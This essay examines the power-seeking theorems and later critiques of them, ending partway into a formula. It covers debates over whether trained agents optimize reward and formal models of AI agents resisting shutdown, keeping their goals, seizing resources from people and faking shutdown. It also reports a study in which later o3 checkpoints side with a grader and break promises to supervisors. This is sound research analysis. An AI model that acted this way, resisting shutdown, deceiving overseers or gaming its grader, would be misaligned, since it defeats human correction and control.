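To turn the theorems' count into a probability, we would have to weight reward functions according to how AI systems are developed, instead of counting them equally. The weights would depend on which rewards developers try, which systems they discard after testing, and what goals training produces from a given reward. They would also have to reflect which differences between states matter for those goals, so that adding a log or a Dreamland to the description doesn't change the forecast. Thorstad likewise asks for assumptions about an agent's capacity to learn and its training environment.

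Such weights can make power-seeking either more or less likely than the count implies. In the simplified Pac-Man game, survival is best for two thirds of the reshuffled goals. If one designer wants a player that ends its own game, and gives it a suitable goal nine times out of ten, survival is best for only one in ten of that designer's players. If another designer gives points for fruit and never thinks about death, survival is best for all of that designer's players, even though the environment and the orbits are the same.

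Developers who reward a system for completing tasks resemble the designer who thinks only about fruit, because a system that is switched off completes nothing. This is the best support for Turner and colleagues' remark that harmless rewards may be hard to specify. But Omohundro made the same argument about the chess robot, and Russell about the coffee, and it doesn't use the count of reshufflings. It also weakens if developers reward the system for accepting shutdown. The theorems' majority would add to the forecast if someone could show that r, developers' bias towards rewards for accepting shutdown, is smaller than n. Showing this would take evidence about developers and their training methods, which the count can't provide.

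## Why does the lead author now doubt that the results apply to trained systems?

Counting reward functions helps predict what trained agents will do only if those agents end up with something like a reward function as their goal. Turner assumed they would when he began work on the theorems, but later decided he was wrong. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already raised the problem with him in an online forum exchange about an early version of the theory.

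### Cheat sheets and spherical cows

Ngo thought that studying optimal policies was misguided from the start. He asked what the optimal policy for a human would look like. It would be the arrangement of neurons best for reproductive fitness. A person built that way would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and nobody uses this imaginary person to predict what actual people do.

Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so it makes sense to ask what that policy looks like. He thought that anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum but works along realistic training paths should have a strong explanation of why. He also thought that optimal behaviour was strictly easier to theorize about than nearly optimal behaviour. Ngo replied that the convergence proofs don't cover the neural networks people actually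 use. Turner had admitted this in a footnote, where he noted that the proofs cover "tabular" algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state. Ngo also denied that anyone has to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about the optimal strategy for the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a system that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

Turner compared their disagreement to the joke about physicists and spherical cows. He had shown how a spherical cow rolls downhill, and Ngo had objected that real cows aren't spheres. Turner thought it was better to start with the sphere and then work out which differences matter, which is the usual defence of a Galilean idealization. Ngo answered that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon altogether. In his version of the joke, the modeller could make the cow spherical only by giving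 it infinite weight, so the cow seemed to roll downhill when the bottom of the hill was actually falling into the cow. An optimal tabular policy, he wrote, is a "cheat sheet" that happens to look like skill in very simple cases.

Addition illustrates Ngo's point. A cheat sheet for adding two numbers of up to four digits needs 100 million entries. A child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry gives the same answers, so both are optimal on these problems and no test limited to four digits can tell them apart. But the child can also add five-digit numbers, which the sheet doesn't cover. Studying the sheet also won't reveal which sums the child will find difficult. If real intelligence relates to optimal policies as the child relates to the sheet, making the model gradually more realistic may never lead to a description of a real agent.

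The theorems describe only what an optimal policy does, but that can still be a good guide to what a skilled agent will do. Turner's best reply relied on this. He first described a case where optimal policies are a bad guide. If the laws of physics would turn an agent into a god after some very convoluted series of actions, then carrying out the series immediately would be optimal for almost any goal, but a real agent would never find it. Avoiding shutdown is different, because people can see that an agent could achieve most goals better by staying on, so a superintelligent agent could see it too. Similarly, Turner didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves.

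A small calculation supports this reply. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in any of 999 other final states, and each of these 1,000 states has an independent, uniformly random reward. Shutdown is the best state with probability 1/1000, so an optimal agent avoids it 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose an agent has discovered only nine of the alternatives to shutdown, and chooses the best of the ten states it knows about. Shutdown is the best of these with probability 1/10, so this agent avoids it 90 per cent of the time. It is far from optimal in general, but it behaves much like the optimal agent on this choice.

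Ngo's remaining objections were to the calculation's assumption that the agent's goal is the reward function. He wrote that the goals agents learn in training might be very different from reward functions. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules of conduct but struggle to learn to plan for consequences. Agents could then do well on almost every reward function without acquiring any reason to seek power. Turner agreed that this was important, but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealized theory made anyone reason worse about AI.

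He later added a note to the exchange, conceding that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his own work much less useful. He still thought the theorems could teach us something interesting about agents with internal goals, though not about optimal policies for a reward function.

### What reward does during training

Turner gave his own version of the objection in an essay called "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by adjusting its parameters directly. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest of them, the agent takes an action a in a state s, and the algorithm then makes the change

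θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, G is the total reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Reward enters only as a multiplier, so Turner compares it to a learning rate that varies from one piece of experience to the next.

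Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter, h, and picks up the trash in front of it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). It starts with h = 0, so the probability is 50 per cent. If it picks up the trash and receives a reward of 1, then with α = 1 the algorithm raises h to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised h to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent. The trained robot consists of the formula and a value of h. It doesn't store the reward, and it will keep picking up trash even if its owner disconnects the reward signal.

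This robot is too simple to have a goal. For agents that do have goals, Turner's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations are mostly about the task, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the agent hasn't yet acted on a thought about reward, training has had no such thought to strengthen.
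3. The agent therefore comes to care about trash, or about something that went along with trash in training.
4. Later it may learn, as a fact about the world, that a certain button delivers reward. But pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing, and the agent would gradually turn into one that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. An agent that cares about trash has a reason not to press it.

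Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He concluded that reinforcement learning would not generally produce such agents, and that a reward function shouldn't be read as a statement of how good different outcomes are. Both conclusions conflict with how he had used reward functions in the theorems, where the numbers attached to states are the agent's goal.

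An obvious objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. He also pointed out that selection for reward is always selection for other things too. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, then selection equally favours seeking reward, seeking the place and seeking red things. This is a good reply to the view that selection must produce a reward optimizer. But if selection favours all three equally, it doesn't make a reward optimizer less likely than the others either, so the case against one depends on the claim about which thoughts come first.

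In the essay, Turner also explains why the convergence proofs he had cited to Ngo don't settle the matter. Value iteration, one of the tabular methods, passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the method would eventually produce a policy of travelling there to take it. People don't learn this way, since they can decide never to try the drug. An AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner doubted that capable agents would explore as thoroughly as the proofs require.

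The argument's fourth step depends on instrumental convergence. The agent leaves the button alone because pressing it would change its goals, and keeping one's final goals unchanged is on Bostrom's list of things useful for many purposes. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. He called this "convergent power-seeking, not reward seeking". The essay undermines only the practice of inferring what an agent wants from its reward function, so someone can accept all of it and still expect a trained agent to resist interference.

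Other researchers thought Turner had gone too far. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to do the task, and that gradient descent, which adjusts the system's parameters, should then tend to find such policies. Ngo said the essay reminded him of a time he had changed his own mind, but that Turner had stated the point much too strongly. Another commenter argued that a simple algorithm can train a network that runs a more sophisticated learning process internally, and that this inner process may pursue reward even though the training algorithm only adjusts parameters.

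Turner had allowed for some of this. He wrote that if an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the relevant task would strengthen a specialised skill. He also hadn't analysed agents that begin as language models, and in 2025 he added that he had not understood in 2022 how much this mattered. A model that has read about reinforcement learning can have thoughts about reward from the first day of training. He accepted that training might well strengthen those thoughts, but wrote that whether it does "still comes down to empirics".

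### The same six goals, learned by trial and error

The count in the theorems changes if reward adjusts a learner's parameters rather than defining its goal. In the simplified Pac-Man game, the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple all matter to an optimal player. A learner is affected only by the rewards it receives, so the apple's reward makes no difference if the learner never reaches the apple in training. Similarly, the value of the items that DQN never found in Montezuma's Revenge made no difference to what it learned.

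If a learner ends up choosing the best outcome it reached during training, the counts over the six ways of assigning the utilities are as follows.

| Outcomes reached in training | Assignments where it survives | Assignments where it dies |
|---|---|---|
| Death, cherry and apple | 4 | 2 |
| Cherry and apple | 6 | 0 |
| Death and cherry | 3 | 3 |
| Death only | 0 | 6 |

The game and the six reward functions are the same in every row. Only the first row matches the theorems. In the second row, the learner survives whatever the reward for death is, because it has never had a chance to learn about that reward. Something similar may be true of shutdown in real training. If developers never let a system experience shutdown as an outcome with a reward attached, the reward assigned to shutdown has no direct effect on the policy.

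This example still favors the theorems by assuming that the learner values each outcome it has reached at exactly the reward it received there. According to Turner's essay, even that may be false. A player rewarded for cherries might have learned to seek red things, and would then go for a red apple in a new maze even if apples had always had a reward of zero.

### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

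Turner's published statements changed over about two years. In June 2022, he made one of his strongest predictions in the abstract of his dissertation. Turner (2022) wrote that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He did not comment on the shift from reward functions to agent goals.

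His 2022 paper with Tadepalli is more careful. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" "somewhat loosely" and refer readers to the essay. They also make their prediction about advanced reinforcement learning conditional on their speculation about rewards and goals. When Turner announced the paper online, he wrote that the 2021 paper had made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target "super strongly" and that the new one made it "less hard". He still thought the new paper had a chance of applying to realistic agents, but he said he felt "ugh" whenever he imagined posting it, because he expected it to encourage worries about utility maximization that he had come to consider subtly misguided.

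On 16 May 2023 he put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post that had introduced the theorems to a wider audience. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do, and that he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not first absorbed the essay on reward. He was milder about the later paper, which he said had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

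By 2024 he was harsher about both. In a memo on arguments for AI risk, he wrote that the idea of reinforcement learning as reward maximization had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he joked that he was something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them.

These statements concern different claims, and he did not give up all of them.

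| Claim | Turner's later position |
|---|---|
| The theorems are mathematically correct | Kept |
| Optimal policies are a good model of highly capable agents | Withdrawn |
| A reward function describes what a trained agent wants | Withdrawn |
| The theorems may apply to an agent that plans towards goals of its own | Kept in the note to Ngo |
| Trained agents might seek power | Kept, for different reasons |

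The fourth claim is the most important for reading the theorems as a minimal model. Turner said they show interesting things about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". He meant an agent that divides the world into possible outcomes in its own way, ranks them, and plans to reach the ones it ranks highest. Applying the theorems to such an agent means reshuffling its own ranking, and the reward function that trained it is not part of the mathematics.

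This version solves one problem with the original. Whether staying on was optimal for most reward functions depended on how the modeller divided the world into states. If the agent has its own categories, the result depends on those instead, however many dream states or log entries a designer adds.

But the agent may distinguish too few outcomes for the count to be informative. Suppose a robot distinguishes only between "coffee delivered" and "coffee not delivered", and shutdown leads to the second. Each side has one outcome, so reshuffling produces a tie between rankings that favour shutdown and rankings that favour avoiding it. The robot still avoids shutdown because it wants the coffee delivered, but Omohundro's and Russell's argument from a particular goal explains that, and the theorems add nothing. Even when an agent does distinguish many outcomes, forecasting its behaviour requires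 knowing which rankings training tends to produce, and moving the goal inside the agent doesn't make that easier to find out.

The fifth claim is based on what training strengthens, rather than on counting reward functions. In a later post, *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner suggested that AI agents might come to want power for its own sake, as well as a means to other goals. Many tasks require an agent to gain some kind of power, such as access, money or influence. Each time an agent completes one of these tasks, it is rewarded for what it did to gain the power, and training may strengthen a general preference for having it. A commenter replied that this still sounded instrumental, like a habit the agent had overlearned because it so often worked. The argument is about the effects of training under either description.

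In his 2024 memo, Turner disputed the idea that large language models would start scheming after ordinary pretraining and a light round of training from human feedback. He explicitly set aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about AI systems that reason at length and train for a very long time on tasks where only the outcome counts, Turner agreed that such training might be dangerous, because people who train a system for agency may well get it. He added that he still didn't think it would lead to disaster by default.

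These later judgments are Turner's own. He wrote the 2023 warning and the 2024 memo in the first person and didn't claim to speak for his four co-authors on the 2021 paper, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. Tadepalli did co-author the 2022 paper, including its footnote about using "reward function" loosely. In the 2021 paper, all five wrote that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, but also that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

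### Do trained models follow the grader?

Turner's essay was mostly an argument from how learning algorithms work, with few observations of large models to support it. Such observations are hard to get, because a model whose goal is to satisfy whatever scores it behaves just like a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended, unless the scorer favors something the developers don't want.

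*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to create that conflict. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints came from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The test had three steps.

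1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties want from computer code. In one set, the "grader" that scores the model's work rewards one style of writing a list, and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second set reverses the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on the first set and another copy on the second.
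3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The reversal is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing, and then follow the grader's preference in order to please the users. If R is the share of programs that use the first style, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't)

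where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of another model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations.

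In the o3 run, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to anything they read. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding evaluations, but smaller and mixed in the other two.

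Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these roles.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
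|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula above to the percentages. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so most of the difference came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

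These results count against the more confident half of Turner's essay. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished, the late checkpoint kept its promise and left the task undone 91 per cent of the time. That is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that gives up the task to get the reward, but it falls short in two ways. First, the documents mention honesty often, which may have encouraged honest behaviour in general, as the low figures for the early checkpoint suggest. Second, Højmark and colleagues measure only whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training, and the test doesn't distinguish between these motives.

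Turner's essay still describes the mechanism correctly. Reinforcement learning changed o3 by adjusting its parameters, and nothing in the algorithm required those parameters to track a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite him to support the claim that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. They explain the trend by arguing that working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that earns reward in almost every training environment. Turner had mentioned this possibility in connection with mazes and sonnets, but he had left out systems that begin as language models, as o3 did. The evidence comes from one model's training run and from versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

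This evidence restores the theorems' original assumption to some extent, because a model that pursues reward has the reward function as its goal. Reversing the grading criteria resembles the reshuffling in the theorems, and the late checkpoint's behaviour followed the reversal much more closely than the early one's. In the 2022 paper's terms, more training had made the model easier to retarget, as Turner and Tadepalli had speculated.

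But in these tests the model faced one option on each side, such as one style against another, so reshuffling could not produce a majority for either. None of the options was shutdown. A model that optimizes for the grader's approval values whatever it predicts the grader currently rewards, rather than valuing states of the world as a reward function lists them. If it predicts that the grader rewards accepting shutdown, it has a reason to accept, at least while it expects to be watched. If it can take control of the grading, it has a reason to do so under almost any reward function, and that reason doesn't depend on how many states lie on either side of the choice.

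## Do differently built models give the same answer?

Three years before the power-seeking theorems first appeared, two researchers published a formal model in which an agent has a reason to seize resources. Their argument doesn't rely on counting states or goals. Comparing that model with the theorems is a form of robustness analysis. Later models changed how goals, choices or training work, and their results only partly agree with the 2021 results.

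### Resources that pay for themselves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides a model universe into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up or produce resources such as energy. Each region's final state determines a number, and the agent's utility is the sum of these numbers. The agent follows a feasible plan that gives the highest utility.

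Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. A plan for that region is a "cheap lunch" if it eventually replaces all the resources it uses and yields new ones. For example, solar panels can generate more energy than it takes to make them. By the main theorem, if the agent could use these new resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. By a further theorem, an agent that does care about the region still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

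The paper's example is a universe of bits in which the agent wants 1s. It can destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, and use that unit to flip another bit. Suppose the agent's own region has four 0s and the people's region has four 1s. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it ends up with four. It will therefore burn them all unless it values a 1 in their region at least half as much as a 1 in its own. Even an agent that gives some weight to 1s in the people's region may not help them much, because it will leave at most one 0 there, even if the people liked their 0s.

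This result holds for every goal that meets the conditions, so it requires no reshuffling and no probabilities for goals. But the conditions remove most of the drawbacks that might make an agent hold back. Acting in one region never distracts the agent from another, and only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter unless the modeller builds a clock into some region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth would be worth stripping because a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million more in living matter. Those figures leave out the resources an agent would use up in taking this energy from people who resist. Under the model, trading with people might be the better plan for an agent that isn't much more powerful than they are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that the model is not suited to working out when an agent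 with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that they are worth pursuing, much as Thorstad does. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would be foolish to build solar panels first.

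To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Each possible outcome gets a number for how well it satisfies her desires. These numbers are independent of each other, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Gallow also lets her care about how she gets a prize, so the same prize reached by two different actions counts as two different outcomes.

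In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they lead to. This is consistent with the 2021 theorems, where the number of outcomes matters because the agent can choose among them. If an action leads to one of a thousand outcomes by chance, Sia can't pick the best one. She values the action at the average of their values, which is as likely to be worse than a single certain outcome as better.

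With three or more actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, each of two others is a coin toss between two different outcomes, and the values she places on all the outcomes come from the same normal distribution. She picks the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, which tends to be less extreme than the value of a single outcome, so the certain outcome is more often the best of the three (and more often the worst). Gallow doubts that this bias leads to Bostrom's list, since the results of some actions on it, such as improving one's own mind, are hard to predict.

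Two more biases appear when one choice follows another. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she waits with probability 4/5, because the best of the five is usually one of the later four. She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes a and b with her present desires, or adopt new desires that would make her choose a. She can then pick the better of two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but has only one available if she changes them. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three, the same fraction as in the Pac-Man game and for the same reason. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the broader idea, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

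A preference for having more choices can conflict with survival. Gallow has Sia choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most five rounds, and Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. There are six plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to five, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the six, her average chance of survival is about 67 per cent. The 2021 theorems don't imply that she will play, because playing never gives her an outcome as certain as the safe one, but they don't support a general bias towards survival either.

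The roulette result depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are drawn independently. Under that assumption, the value of being alive after one round is unrelated to the value of being alive after two, although most goals we can think of would give them similar values. If Sia cares only about whether she lives or dies, she either takes the safe option or plays every round, and the number of possible plans makes no difference. A goal such as "as many paperclips as possible" gives similar values to similar worlds, and independent draws almost never produce such a goal.

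Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival, but his result for resources depends on whether the model includes the choices they make possible later. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take some money or leave it, and each option leads to a single outcome. Her desires will favour taking it half the time. If taking the money instead lets her choose among ten outcomes later, they will favour taking it ten times out of eleven. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include such later choices in their model and leave out most of the downsides of acquiring resources. Gallow replies that real decisions include those downsides, and he is right that nobody can know them without knowing something about what Sia wants. But Bostrom claimed only that certain means are useful in "a wide range of situations", so finding some decisions without the bias doesn't refute him. Gallow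 acknowledges that he has no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face.

### When does one position give more power than another?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about random goals. The agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Its goal is a utility function over those outcomes, drawn at random from a probability distribution. Reassigning the same utilities among the outcomes must produce an equally likely goal, every region of possible goals must have some probability, and goals that value all outcomes equally must have none. The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent, and the results have to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

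Tarsney uses these random agents to define three strengths of instrumental convergence. In a choice between two positions, a ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. He then tries four definitions of power, all of which compare the lotteries the agent can bring about from each position. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

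| Position A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

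The first definition gives a simple argument for survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it could have produced the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then staying alive leaves it with that lottery and usually others. Gallow would object that the agent may care whether it is alive, even if the rest of the world turns out the same. Suppose a living agent could either leave the world as its death would have left it or change it in one way. Tarsney's description has two outcomes, so half of random agents strictly prefer to live and the other half are indifferent. If the indifferent agents flip a coin, 75 per cent of all agents choose to live. Gallow's description has three outcomes, and 67 per cent choose to live if the values of those outcomes are identically distributed. Survival is favoured on both descriptions, but it is guaranteed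 to be at least as good as death only on Tarsney's.

Most real choices involve giving something up, so the four definitions may all fail to apply. Tarsney proves that no definition can both rank every pair of positions and correctly predict the behavior of random agents. A version of his example has four outcomes. From the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. From the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and get each of the other three with probability 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

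| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Every reshuffling of the first goal favours the power to rule something out, while every reshuffling of the second favours the power to raise something. Forecasting which power an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing which kind of goal is more common, and the two positions don't determine that. Counting orbits, the sets of reshufflings of each goal, doesn't help because there is one orbit on each side.

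Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that had it could bring about any outcome for certain, and no position is better than that, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power, and much less so if they live among many other powerful agents, as people do. Even with a good chance of success, an agent has to compare trying for absolute power with what it can expect if it doesn't try. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and not trying is worth 0.9. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If not trying is worth only 0.2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

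Power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping someone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Showing that power-seeking leads to the disempowerment of humanity requires a further argument about conflicting aims. Tarsney leaves that argument to others, as he does the claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be even roughly random.

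### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, both at DeepMind, tried to connect random goals to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They accept Turner's point that an agent may learn a goal other than the reward function that trained it. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the action the trained agent would take is optimal in every state it visited in training.

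One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent trying to reach the coin would behave the same way as one trying to reach the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns a trained agent that arrives in a new state and can either shut down or carry on. It has never visited the shutdown state or any of the other states it could now reach. Rewards can't be negative. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. The proof has four steps.

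1. Suppose that shutting down is strictly best under some goal in the set. Take a state that the agent could keep revisiting, where γ is high enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. Shutdown must have a higher reward than that state, because otherwise revisiting it would be at least as good.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer best.
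3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap leaves the rewards it received there unchanged. The new goal is therefore also in the set.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour carrying on. The retargetability theorem of 2022 then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

For example, suppose a robot can shut down or go to one of two places and stay there. If γ is 0.9, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times a single visit. The rewards are 30, 2 and 1 in some order. If shutdown is worth 30, the robot shuts down, because staying in the better place is worth only 20. Swapping the 30 with either of the other rewards makes the robot stay on. It avoids shutdown in four of the six arrangements, a fraction of exactly n/(n + 1) for n = 2.

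Counting the shutdown reward only once makes avoidance more common than in the 2021 model, where an agent in a terminal state keeps receiving its reward forever. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the Pac-Man player chose death in two of the six assignments. The robot avoids shutdown in all six, since even a place with a reward of 5 gives it a total of 50 if it stays there. A modeller who treats shutdown as a lasting condition that an agent could value, rather than a single event, would find a smaller majority of reward assignments that favour avoiding it.

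The third step also needs an assumption that the proof doesn't state. Suppose the robot trained in an office with an open door to the street and never went through it. A goal that made the street extremely rewarding would not fit this behaviour, because the best action would have been to leave. Some reshufflings of the street's rewards would therefore fall outside the set. The step holds if the robot could not reach the new states during training. Krakovna and Kramar assume instead that the robot can't get from the new states back to any it knew in training, and neither condition guarantees the other.

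Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax or test. Two concern what the agent learns:

- training gives the agent a goal, which they treat as equivalent to a reward function;
- the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set.

The other assumptions are that the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, γ is high, and the agent can't return from the new situation to any state from training.

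The result depends most on the second assumption in the list, which failed for the network that learned to add. CoinRun is another reason to doubt it, because running to the end is arguably the simpler habit, and an agent that prefers simple habits isn't drawing goals evenly. The theorem does show, more narrowly, that rewarding good behaviour in training doesn't rule out goals that favour resisting shutdown if the training never involved shutdown, because the behaviour is then compatible with goals of both kinds. The proof depends on shutdown being absent from training, so it would no longer apply if the agent experienced shutdown there and was rewarded for accepting it.

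### Small changes and imitation shutdowns

Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in an entirely new place. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) starts with an agent that does shut down and examines whether it still will if its environment changes slightly. The paper measures the distance between two environments by comparing the rewards for each action and the states it leads to, then comparing those states in the same way, and so on.

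The first result is about near-optimal policies. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. If the environment then changes by a small enough amount, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. Applying a result about ideal agents to merely good ones requires this kind of continuity. The result also means that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable in these models, because if the reward function makes shutting down the best plan by a clear margin, it remains the best plan after small changes to the environment.

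The result requires that no other state in the changed environment closely resembles shutdown, and it can fail completely without this condition. Gunter and colleagues add a state in which the agent "plays dead". The agent earns almost no reward there and can do almost nothing, but at each step it has a tiny chance of leaving. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent stays for a thousand steps on average and then resumes its activity. The new environment can be as close to the old one as we like, yet no near-optimal policy in it ever shuts down.

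They compare this to deception, which is partly fair because an observer would see the agent stay still for a long time. In the formal construction, however, every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the imitation, so no policy can reach real shutdown. The example is therefore better evidence that engineers might build a faulty off switch than that an agent would prefer one.

Gunter and colleagues' second result doesn't use rewards. It treats a language model as a fixed policy whose states are the model's internal representations of its input. The model's output changes only at a limited rate as the representation changes, which limits how quickly the chance of not shutting down can grow as inputs move away from those in testing. They acknowledge that the safe distance may be too small to be useful. Eventual shutdown is also a weak form of safety, since an agent could resist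 shutdown for a long time before accepting it. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at every step would satisfy the definition for near-optimal policies, even though it would take a million steps on average to shut down.

### Which traits spread during training?

None of these models describes how training changes an agent. A newer group of models does, by borrowing from evolutionary biology. The Price equation says how much more common a trait becomes when some of its carriers leave more copies than others. If we ignore changes in the copying itself, it is

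change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, z) / w̄

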